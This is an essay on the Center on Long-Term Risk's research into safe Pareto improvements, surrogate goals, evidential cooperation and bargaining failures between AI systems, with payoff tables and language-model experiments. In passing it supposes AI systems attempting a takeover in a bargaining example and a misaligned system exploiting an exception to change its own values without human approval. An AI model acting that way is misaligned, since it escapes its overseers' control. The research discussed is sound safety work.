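Oesterheld worked out the mathematics with Vincent Conitzer, who now heads the Carnegie Mellon lab. In their 2021 paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, they imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country chooses whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to send an army or only its leader. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

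| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other does, so both arm. This leaves the top left corner of the payoff matrix, a version of Chicken in which the countries go to war if both make demands.

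The parliaments leave the decision to expert representatives, whose judgement they trust more than their own. Neither parliament can predict how the experts will play, but both can change the experts' instructions. Both parliaments tell their representatives to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3 to each side. The representatives still face the same Chicken game, so they should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, the two leaders now argue in the desert instead, which is actually worth 1 to each country. If one side would have yielded, it still does, and the payoffs are still 2 and 0.

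A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. Π(Γ) denotes the outcome the representatives reach when they play a game Γ, and *u*ᵢ denotes player *i*'s true payoff. A second game Γˢ may have fewer strategies than Γ and different payoffs for the representatives to pursue. It is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if, with certainty, *u*ᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player *i*. The improvement is strict if at least one player has some chance of doing better.

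"Safe" means that nobody needs to estimate how likely war was. With an estimate, one can also calculate the gain. In the equilibrium where each side demands one time in four, war breaks out one time in sixteen and each country's average payoff is 0.75. Under the new instructions, each country's average payoff is 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer derive SPIs from two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that representatives never choose a strategy that another beats in every case, and that removing such strategies doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. The main theorem is that a new game is an SPI exactly when one can match each possible outcome of the old game to outcomes of the new one that are at least as good for everyone. Finding SPIs from these assumptions is NP-complete,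 so no known method is fast on every large game. Finding them becomes easy if the players may invent new strategies and attach any achievable payoffs to them.

In the desert example, both countries must change their instructions, each on the condition that the other does too. If Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia could march in and leave it with −5. Some SPIs, including Bob's surrogate goal, need only one side to act. In another of the paper's examples, one robot has an incentive to steal from a resource that a second robot manages, and the second wastes effort guarding it. If the first robot's owner instructs it not to steal, the second can stop guarding the resource.

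The argument depends mostly on the assumption about equivalent games. That assumption is plausible if representatives really pursue the payoffs they are given, but a representative who secretly knows that a clash between leaders is harmless, and cares, would demand the desert more often. Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the argument, which DiGiovanni's agenda discusses. An SPI is better than the default instructions, but it may not be better than every other option a country has. The theorem doesn't rule out that Aliceland might do better still by publicly ordering its army into the desert whatever happens, if Bobbesia would then give way.

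### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether self-interested players would choose an SPI. The players maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs about each other, which may be wrong. Each submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then acts.

Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their owners. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both owners get 0. If each assistant expects the other to yield, each insists on its owner's preferred slot and the meeting doesn't happen.

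A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default. It first checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what would happen if both played their defaults. If the result is wasteful, it proposes something better for both, and if the two proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise it plays its default. The two assistants could end up in slot 3 this way without conceding anything. In a grimmer example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One insists on a half share, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they still make the same demands and fail to agree, but both then attempt a takeover and the device is not set off.

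But renegotiation works only if the proposals match. If one assistant will renegotiate only to slot 1 and the other only to slot 2, they are left with the original outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept. This set can depend on the other's program, and a fixed rule then picks an outcome from the overlap between the two sets.

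The outcomes a player should put in its set depend on each player's floor, which is the worst payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain from a change without somebody else losing. In the meeting example, the floor is 1 for each owner. In Clifton's game of Chicken, it is −1 for each driver, which is what a driver gets by swerving while the other drives on, compared with −10 in a crash. A player can safely add outcomes that bring both sides up to their floors, as long as they give the other side no more than its floor. The other side then has no reason to bargain harder, because the offer is no better for it than giving in completely. The central theorem is that, under certain assumptions, each player is at least as well off making this addition, and if both make it, neither ends up below its floor.

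The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that, under mutually assured destruction, this would prevent annihilation if each side would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

The paper also proves that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this floor. In any game that mixes shared and opposed interests, the players can hold beliefs that leave them no better off than the floor, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. A more generous offer would backfire, because the other side could then remove the first player's favourite outcome from its own set and count on getting the offer. Renegotiation can therefore prevent the worst disasters, but the rest of the bargaining problem remains open.

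The assumptions are demanding. The players know all the payoffs, read each other's code exactly and submit their programs at the same time. They can choose from a continuous range of outcomes, as they could by drawing lots. A player who expects the same payoff with or without renegotiation chooses to renegotiate. Above all, each player is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the floor outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this last assumption mild, since a program gains nothing by punishing renegotiation. Lukas Finnveden, who also gave input on DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, has since pointed out a weakness in the paper's program, which offers the floor to anyone who uses the same kind of program, including someone who bargains harder because of the offer and has little to lose by doing so. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but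 the agenda lists the proof as future work.

### Where SPIs exist

Aliceland can trust the new instructions only if it can see that Bobbesia's representative really treats a harmless clash as a disaster. This is Baumann's credibility problem again. It has no good solution when the people with something at stake make the decisions themselves, because nobody can rewrite a president's preferences. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) consider promises that anyone can check afterwards, which courts could enforce or people might keep to protect their reputations. The simplest is disarmament, a promise not to use certain moves. The more flexible kind uses a token game, in which the players first promise what they will really do for each combination of written moves, then write their moves on slips of paper and turn them over.

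The paper's example is a dispute over a sea passage. Each country is confident of winning, which would be worth 5 to it and nothing to the loser. No agreement can give both countries the 5 they expect, because no outcome is worth more than 7 in total. A token game can still help by giving the winner 5 and the loser 2, so a country that expects to win is no worse off, and a country that turns out to be wrong does better.

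Token games, unlike changed instructions, require that a clash still hurt the players. The players now pursue their own real payoffs, so they would play more aggressively if a clash were harmless. In a later example, two players in a game of Chicken get −9 each from a crash. The token game improves this to an average of −2, which they reach by drawing lots between a real crash and mutual swerving. Given the payoffs, five in every twelve draws must end in a real crash.

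The next two papers are about how widely SPIs apply. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, November 2025) considers somebody who decides which game other people will play, such as the designer of an auction. Suppose the designer can assume only that certain outcomes in one game go with certain outcomes in another. Determining whether one game is sure to turn out better is then intractable in general (co-NP-complete). But the usual assumptions, such as the one about equivalent games, have a special structure that makes a few simple rules of inference enough to reach every valid conclusion, and a computer can apply these rules quickly.

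In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (November 2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld study which games have SPIs. Clifton's Chicken doesn't have one of the basic kind. In each of its three outcomes without a crash, the drivers' payoffs add up to 0, the highest total possible, so no change can improve any of the three for one driver without hurting the other. An equivalent game must stretch or shift all of a player's payoffs by the same rule, so if those three outcomes stay fixed, the crash stays at −10 too. The desert game avoids this problem only because its payoffs include a harmless way to clash.

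Sauerberg and Oesterheld expand the possibilities in three ways:

- **Burning money.** This sounds like pure waste, but it can make an SPI possible. In one game, the new version has to raise a payoff pair from (4, 0) to (5, 0), and no available outcome gives the first player 5 without giving the second player something too. The players can take (5, 5) instead, and the second player burns 5.
- **Payments between players.** These can create SPIs even in games where every strategy is worth considering.
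- **Outside bettors.** The players sell a stranger a contract that pays out depending on the token game. SPIs then exist in practically every game in which the total payoff can vary.

Chicken shows how a bet could work. The drivers promise that if both write "drive on", they will both actually swerve and each pay the stranger 10. A stranger who thinks both will write "drive on" one time in a hundred would pay up to 0.2 for the contract, or 0.1 to each driver. With the contract, every outcome is better by 0.1 for both drivers. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each driver's average rises from −0.1 to 0, as good as if both always swerved. However, the stranger would profit from a clash and might try to provoke one.

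In tests on randomly generated games, the new methods produced SPIs substantially more often than earlier ones, and the gains were larger. Payments between players helped most. This is encouraging for the theory, though random games may look little like real disputes. The results all assume that players make binding agreements before play begins, and a commitment race threatens such agreements.

The literature on SPIs is small. The November 2026 paper and the four earlier theoretical papers it lists have six authors between them: Oesterheld, Conitzer, Sauerberg, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé. The work has passed peer review at established conferences and journals, but few researchers without ties to CLR or the Carnegie Mellon lab have built on it. It reached another audience in March 2026, when Sauerberg's talk on SPIs opened the Cooperative AI Foundation's new seminar series, *Fellows' Spotlight*.

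### Teaching language models to mind burnt money

Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experimental test of surrogate goals, a study of language models, in April 2026. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent firm threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the firm's directory. Each scenario also has a version in which the party making the threat says it will burn the same amount of its own money, and a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. A method succeeds if the model gives in to threats to burn money as often as it originally gave in to ordinary threats.

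They tried four methods:

1. **A prompt** that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning**, or further training, in which the model learns to answer the threat to burn money with the answers it would give to the ordinary threat.
3. **Three separate steps.** The model first decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a fresh copy rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and another fresh copy responds. The last copy never learns that the original threat was harmless.
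4. **The three steps with a trained translator**, in which fine-tuning improves the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three steps came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning worked better with the model's own answers than with a stronger model's.

To check for side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash. A surrogate goal that works properly should not change what a model does in these scenarios. The three-step method changed the models' choices by 1 to 5 percentage points, fine-tuning by about 9, and the simple prompt by just over 5 if the model wrote out its reasoning and by more than 10 if it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused to answer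 more often, while GPT-4 scored about as well as before. On the whole, the three-step method looks best, since it is designed to change the model's behavior only when it detects a threat.

The models were hard to test. Some never gave in to any threat, which would have made success automatic, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore had to write elaborate prompts to get sensible behaviour that they could measure. GPT-3.5 refused the rewriting step so often that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

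These models are also several generations behind those of late 2026. The fine-tuning was done on GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other main models were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models would probably follow the three steps more reliably, but they may respond to threats quite differently in the first place. More importantly, the study had no threatener. It showed that an agent can treat two threats alike, but didn't test whether a threatener would believe this, which is the problem behind one of the two key obstacles that Baumann described in 2018. Real threats are also messier. A business facing hostile advertising might run advertisements of its own, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burnt money would be.

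### CLR's 2026 agenda

By 2026 CLR had made SPIs one of its two main research subjects. DiGiovanni's agenda focuses on why AI systems might fail to use them. DiGiovanni acknowledges that advanced systems will probably use SPIs without anyone's help, since everybody gains. But DiGiovanni argues that the work is still worth doing because a failure could be catastrophic, and because people or early AI systems might close off the option by mistake. If advanced systems will probably use SPIs anyway, the work can make only a limited difference.

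An agent might refuse an SPI for three reasons:

- The other side might agree to the SPI and then make higher demands, because conflict has become less costly. Insured drivers may take more risks in the same way.
- The other side might stay out of the SPI and bargain harder against anyone willing to take part.
- The two sides might insist on different SPIs, which is the original bargaining problem over again.

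The natural answer to the first is to take part in a safe Pareto improvement only if the other side's demands don't depend on one's participation. This condition is hard to define. Suppose an agent demands 60 percent of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. Its demand is independent in the sense that participation doesn't change it, but not in the sense that the prospect of a safe Pareto improvement raised it. Researchers disagree about which standard matters.

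The answer affects when Bob should give his agent a surrogate goal. If Bob first decides how tough the agent should be, knowing that it will later care about burnt money, he can order it to refuse every demand at no risk to himself. Alice can foresee this and stick to advertisements. If the agent gets the surrogate goal first and then sets its own policy, it has something to lose from refusing and no reason to be tougher than before. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if they precede every other bargaining commitment, and a commitment race could remove the chance to adopt them in time.

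Sensible safety rules could also rule out SPIs. To guard against misalignment, a developer might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal when it most needed one. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. This exception would be easy to write, but a misaligned system could exploit it to justify changing its values.

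In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) more likely. Outside guests urged CLR to clarify the concepts first and to look for cases of plainly bad model behaviour. CLR wrote the agenda in response and published it in April. It has since posted a guide to designing evaluations and a brief report on its first ones, which examine whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. DiGiovanni's impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material.

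The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says a shortage of staff is holding back its research on safe Pareto improvements in particular, and only one of its 2026 summer fellows worked on them. In August it planned to run a four-week online course to find and train recruits, with office hours from DiGiovanni, and it hoped to hire afterwards. CLR has since posted plans for 2027, which it says may well change as experts comment on them.

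CLR has not reported that any AI company has adopted one of its proposals. In April 2026 it had not yet written its pitch to the companies. It planned to make modest requests, such as putting good explanations of SPIs into training data and not ruling SPIs out where keeping the option open has little downside. A company could have done something similar without announcing it. The best evidence of interest from a prominent outsider is that Paul Christiano discussed surrogate goals on the 80,000 Hours podcast and later gave DiGiovanni substantial input on the agenda, though according to the acknowledgements this doesn't amount to full endorsement.

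## Cooperation with agents one can never meet, 2017 to 2026

Surrogate goals work only if a threatener can find out about them. In August 2017, four months before Baumann's post on surrogate goals, Oesterheld proposed a way for agents to cooperate even if they can never observe each other.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argues that everyone who cares about what happens elsewhere should act on a compromise between their own values and those of distant agents who reason as they do. The universe is probably very large, perhaps infinite, so it probably holds civilisations that no signal from Earth will ever reach. Some of their members presumably reason much as people here do but want different things. If such an agent faces a similar choice, a person's decision on Earth is evidence about what that agent decides. By giving some weight to the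 values of these agents, people on Earth make it more likely that the agents are doing the same for them.

Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, after Douglas Hofstadter's word for cooperating with somebody because they reason as you do. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The idea makes campaigning for one's own moral view less attractive, because distant counterparts with opposing views are probably campaigning too and the efforts may cancel out.

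### A choice that is also evidence

Suppose Carla lives on Earth and Dov lives in a galaxy she can never reach. Each can give up 1 unit of payoff to promote the other's values, which gives the other 3 units. Carla's payoff is listed first.

| | Dov helps | Dov refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Carla helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Carla refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under causal decision theory, Carla considers only what her choice brings about. She can't affect Dov's choice, and helping lowers her payoff by 1 whatever he does, so she should refuse. Under evidential decision theory, she considers what she would expect to happen if she learned that she had chosen each option. Let *p* be the probability that Dov helps if she helps, and *q* the probability that he helps if she refuses. Her expected payoff is 3*p* − 1 if she helps and 3*q* if she refuses, so helping is better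 when *p* − *q* is greater than one third. If Dov is an exact copy of her, the difference is 1 and she should help. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.4, the difference is 0.2 and she should refuse.

Carla's influence on any one stranger is probably far smaller than that, but there may be a great many strangers. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any given ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue ones.

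Oesterheld explained in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide* that an agent need not be helped by the same agents it helps. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. Alice should help Charlie, the agent whose choice is evidence about her own. Her doing so is evidence that Bob follows the same rule, and if he does, he helps Alice.

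The calculation changes if most of the agents who decide as Carla does also share her values, because when they help strangers, they give up things that Carla wants too. Suppose that if Carla decides to help, 100 agents across the universe help, including her.

| Helpers with other values | Gain to Carla's values | Loss to Carla's values | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 50 | +100 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
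| 10 | 30 | 90 | −60 |

Carla now gains from helping only if more than a quarter of the helpers have values different from hers. So she could be right about the size of the universe and about decision theory and still lose by cooperating.

### Treutlein's bargaining model

The parties to this cooperation cannot discuss how much weight each one's values should get. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) still treats the question as a bargaining problem. Oesterheld had suggested rescaling everyone's goals to a common unit and maximising the sum. Treutlein shows that an efficient outcome requires everyone to maximise the same weighted sum, but that the usual ways of rescaling can leave some parties worse off than if nobody had cooperated, so those parties would have no reason to join.

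Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains relative to having no deal. It leaves every party better off, and it follows from a few principles that many agents might accept. Similar agents could therefore arrive at it separately, much as two people who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station.

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's values is worth one point to her, wherever it is spent. Bob's values have diminishing returns, so that *x* units spent in one place are worth √(2*x*) points to him. If each spends only on their own values, Alice gets 10 points and Bob gets 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets 11.3 points and Bob gets 3.84, because 1.85 units spent in each of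 two places are worth more to him than 5 units spent in one.

The model assumes a finite number of agents who follow evidential decision theory and commit themselves once and for all. It also assumes that value adds up across the universe, which excludes agents who care about average happiness. Treutlein concedes that assuming a finite number of agents is awkward, since an infinite universe is the most likely setting for ECL.

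Real agents don't know who else is out there. Let *p*(*t*′ | *t*) be the probability that an agent with values *t* gives to another agent's having values *t*′. In a large universe, a compromise benefits values *t* if

Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × (gain from an agent with values *t*′) ≥ *p*(*t* | *t*) × (loss from an agent with values *t*),

where the sum runs over all the other value systems. The table of Carla's helpers is this inequality with two value systems.

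The gains shrink quickly as each side lowers its estimate of how many agents hold the other values. In a simple case, two value systems have equal resources, and returns grow with the square root of spending. If each side thinks half of all agents hold the other values, it spends half its resources on those values and expects to gain 41 percent. If it thinks a quarter do, it spends a tenth and expects to gain about 5 percent. If it thinks a tenth do, the expected gain is 0.6 percent. Treutlein uses Stuart Armstrong's term "double decrease" for this effect, because each side gives less and also puts less weight on what it might receive. The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do with logarithmic returns.

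The model leaves two problems open. Some parties can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise that includes everyone and forming a smaller one, and it isn't clear what "no deal" means when nobody negotiates. A deeper difficulty is that Carla can't first settle what her choice reveals about Dov and then choose, because Dov's reasoning depends in turn on what his choice reveals about her. Max Daniel, who had introduced many effective altruists to s-risks, commented on a draft that this difficulty was connected to his doubts about whether ECL had practical implications for humans. He thought writing on ECL had underemphasised the difficulty.

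### Does ECL tell anyone what to do?

The main objection came from within the group, in DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, which argues that ECL probably gives no practical guidance to humans or early AI systems, and probably none to advanced ones. DiGiovanni expects agents' decisions to be much more correlated with those of agents who share their values, as in the bottom row of Carla's table. CLR dates the essay to December 2025, but Jim Buhler cites it as a 2023 text published in 2024.

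Buhler had made a similar case in June 2023, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. Buhler argues that one agent's choice is evidence about another's only if the two have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. Human reasoning is so unstable that even a change of mood might break the link. Any link that does exist probably comes from a shared origin, such as common genes or experiences, which also shapes values. For example, Alice after lunch has far more in common with Alice before lunch than with a randomly chosen alien who has also heard of superrationality. Buhler fully accepts ECL in theory, but thinks that the agents linked to any given person either share that person's values or have values nobody could predict.

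In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of answers to common objections, Chi Nguyen and colleagues base their case on an agent's abstract decision to commit itself to benefiting the combined values of everyone with whom it cooperates in this way. If agents all over the universe face roughly that same choice, differences in their concrete options matter much less. A commenter replied that intending to help is different from helping, and that an agent's decision whether to make a real sacrifice is evidence about others who face the same sacrifice, but perhaps about nobody else. The commenter was also wary of irreversibly changing one's values based on such a complicated argument.

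The commitment reply helps with the problem of differing options, but it doesn't show that the agents who make the commitment have varied values. Nobody has a good estimate of what share of them have other values. How much this matters depends on how much an agent gives up by helping. If an agent gives up 1 unit of value to provide help worth 99, helping is worthwhile as long as more than one helper in a hundred has other values. The objection is therefore much weaker against small actions that would suit almost anyone than against a change of career. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such small actions for now, along with work to make future AI systems cooperative. DiGiovanni has since written that the objection "basically holds up".

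### Who took it up

The Center on Long-Term Risk's own interest in ECL was intermittent. Its *Overview* of the subject lists work from 2017 and 2018, then nothing until 2023, and describes ECL as "not currently one of our research priorities".

A few prominent people outside CLR took the idea seriously. Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of posts in a personal capacity, beginning with *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which credits Oesterheld with the idea. Finnveden estimated that ECL strengthens the case for building AI systems that benefit other value systems by a factor of 1.5 to 10. Paul Christiano guessed that knowing all the answers about ECL would be worth 5 to 10 percent as much as knowing all the answers about alignment, and later said that the figures behind this guess were too low. Both estimates, which Nguyen and colleagues report,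 are rough.

Oesterheld, Nguyen and Emery Cooper then formed a small team to work on what they call acausal safety. "Acausal" describes dealings between agents who can't affect each other, and also trades in which each side predicts or simulates the other. On its Manifund fundraising page, *Acausal safety*, the team warned that AI systems might end up following causal decision theory, because most training that pits AI systems against each other rewards it and AI companies give the matter little thought. An agent that follows causal decision theory has reason to make sure its successors follow it too, so an accidental preference could become permanent. The team knew of nobody else working on the problem close to full-time.

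Nguyen raised $80,050 for the project in five donations. Thomas Larsen, one of the donors, had heard only good things about the team but thought it fairly likely that they would make no progress, and wasn't sure that progress would do more good than harm. The team later shifted much of its effort to measuring how well language models reason about questions without checkable answers, such as those in philosophy. Nguyen reported that Anthropic had shown much interest in the resulting dataset, which suggests demand for the dataset more than for acausal safety.

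The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) returned to the subject in 2025, when it condensed earlier internal work on an "overseer's manual" meant to help people keep AI systems from making high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade. For example, an AI might commit to a deal before it had thought of a better policy. CLR also considers safe Pareto improvements useful for such trades. It planned to hire someone whose duties would include coordinating the acausal safety community.

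### What language models do when told they are alike

Researchers can't study distant civilisations, but they can study copies of one language model, which already deal with each other on behalf of different users. For *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent. Conitzer, who heads the Carnegie Mellon lab, was a co-author.

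When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o almost always refused to cooperate. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0 percent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when similarity was 80 percent, then fell to zero as similarity increased further. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to serve their own interests, much as Carla would.

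Some of the cooperation had little to do with real similarity. Three models cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were pure noise. When models read each other's reasoning and judged the similarity, they consistently rated it high. An agent that overestimates similarity would cooperate with agents that do not reciprocate.

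In its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote, Anthropic also found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and others had first reported this trend in 2025. A leading AI company's interest in measuring these attitudes is the best sign that the topic has spread. But the attitude questions are imperfect. Cooper gives the example of a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that a training method will produce an agent inclined to causal decision theory. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The answer counts as support for causal decision theory, but it may only reflect a view about when assistants should speak up.

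A favourable attitude would not be enough for cooperation. In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, Chan (2025) studied related behaviour in language models. One reader replied that cooperation between different models would also require other abilities, possibly quite advanced ones.

### Why so few people work on it

One possible reason is that the premises are contested. Many academic philosophers support causal decision theory, while only a significant minority support evidential decision theory. The philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues, Oesterheld among them, argued in 2021 that even people who doubt the evidential theory should usually follow it, because far more is at stake if it is right. But Nguyen and colleagues are themselves uncomfortable applying that argument to someone who considers the theory almost certainly false. Contested premises also can't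 explain why Buhler and DiGiovanni lost interest, since Buhler accepts the theory and still sees no way to act on it.

Caution about publicity probably played a smaller part. The acausal safety team did not plan to say much in public "given the esoteric nature of our work", and much of CLR's writing on acausal trade stayed internal. But Oesterheld had already published the founding paper in 2017, asked for comments on a public forum and given a talk on it at an effective altruism conference in London, so the idea could have spread before anyone became cautious. The team has since drafted 10 to 15 posts to explain the field to outsiders.

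The lack of experiments explains more. Carla had no way to observe how many distant agents decide as she does or what they want, so a newcomer who accepted ECL could do little except more philosophy. The work that reached Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic concerns how language models reason and play games, which researchers can measure. That work does not test ECL's hardest premise, because two copies of a chatbot resemble each other far more than a human resembles an alien.

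## The turn to conflict between AI systems, 2019 to 2022

From 2019 the group put most of its effort into AI systems that can meet, bargain and fight, unlike the agents in evidential cooperation, which can never meet. The Effective Altruism Foundation, then the parent charity of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), set out the change in its plans for 2020. It based these plans on a new research agenda by Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics whom it had recently hired part-time.

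The agenda's preface divides s-risks into those from malevolence, accidents and conflict, and ranks those from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected. It singles out threats "against altruistic values", the kind of extortion Althaus and Gloor described, in which a callous party extorts a compassionate one by threatening to make others suffer. The preface gives no estimates to support its ranking. The foundation's plans list near misses, malevolence and rights for digital minds as very important topics that the agenda leaves out.

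Conflict also had practical advantages as a research topic. According to the foundation, people worried about s-risks and people worried about extinction had collaborated little until 2018. Other effective altruists had advised the foundation to do less public moral advocacy and more research, and it agreed. Studying wars between AI systems suited that plan because people can want to prevent such wars without holding special views about suffering, and political scientists had studied the causes of war for decades. In May 2019 the foundation held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers from organizations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They rated its content 4.3 out of 5 and judged the workshop about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. People who choose to attend a workshop tend to like it, so the ratings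 are weak evidence that anyone changed their research.

### What counts as a cooperation failure

Clifton uses "cooperation failure" to mean potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in dealings between actors who have transformative AI. The term covers wars, coercion and long-lasting social dilemmas. The actors may be AI agents or people with powerful but narrow AI tools. AI is transformative if it changes the world at least as much as agriculture or industry did.

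A social dilemma is, roughly, a game in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each player has a reason not to. Let *R* be the payoff to each player if both cooperate and *P* the payoff if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. Clifton requires that *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and that there be greed (*T* > *R*), fear (*P* > *S*) or both. The agenda gives three examples, including the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or get less by hunting alone.

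| Game | *R* | *T* | *S* | *P* | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | 1 | −1 | −10 | 1 | −9 |

Reassurance is enough in the Stag Hunt, because a hunter who trusts the other has no reason to defect. It makes things worse in Chicken, where a driver who is sure the other will swerve should drive on. Clifton clearly means to include Chicken in the definition, but it narrowly fails the third condition because 2*R* and *T* + *S* are both 0.

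### Why rational parties fight

War wastes resources, so rational opponents should prefer a deal that reflects their chances of winning. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon proposed three reasons why they might fight anyway: they cannot divide what they are fighting over, they have private information, or they cannot commit to a deal. Clifton applies all three to AI but considers the last two more plausible, because a lottery mostly solves the problem of dividing what is at stake. In Powell's example, two countries draw lots for a territory.

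Private information can rule out every peaceful deal. In an example with invented numbers, two countries want a territory worth 100 to each. Each country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. Equally matched countries each win half of their wars, and a strong country beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, so a strong country expects to win 65 percent of the time. If each side loses 10 by fighting, a strong country expects to get 55 from war, and no division of the territory gives two strong countries 55 each. They could agree to give more to whichever side is stronger, but then a weak country would pretend to be strong.

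If fighting cost each side 15 or more, a strong country would expect at most 50 from war, and an even split would always keep the peace. This illustrates a theorem Clifton cites from the political scientists Fey and Ramsay, that a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough. But the theorem assumes that both sides know what war would cost and agree on the odds of winning. Clifton suggests that a trusted third party might estimate the odds, but the two sides would have to agree on whom to trust.

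Even two parties with no secrets and a divisible prize may need to make commitments when power is shifting between them. Suppose the territory yields 10 this year and 90 over all later years, and the winner of a war keeps it for good. An established power would win a war this year with probability 0.7. Next year, when its rival's new AI systems are ready, that probability falls to 0.3. Fighting still reduces each side's payoff by 10.

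| | Established power | Rising power |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 | 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 |
| Permanent 65:35 split | 65 | 35 |
| Peace this year, new bargain next year | at most 47 | at least 53 |

Both sides prefer the permanent split to war this year. But a year from now, the split would give the rising power 35 percent of 90, or 31.5, while it could expect 0.7 × 90 − 10 = 53 from a war. It would therefore demand at least 53, leaving the established power at most 37. Even if the established power took all 10 this year, its total would be at most 47, so it attacks now. Both sides know all the numbers and can divide the territory as they like, but they still fight because the rising power can't commit to keeping the split next year.

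Rapid progress in AI could shift power this quickly. But if it also let the rising power build AI systems that verifiably never demand more than 35 percent, the rival would have no reason to attack. The ability to make binding commitments also causes crashes in Chicken, so better commitment devices could make AI systems either safer or more dangerous to each other.

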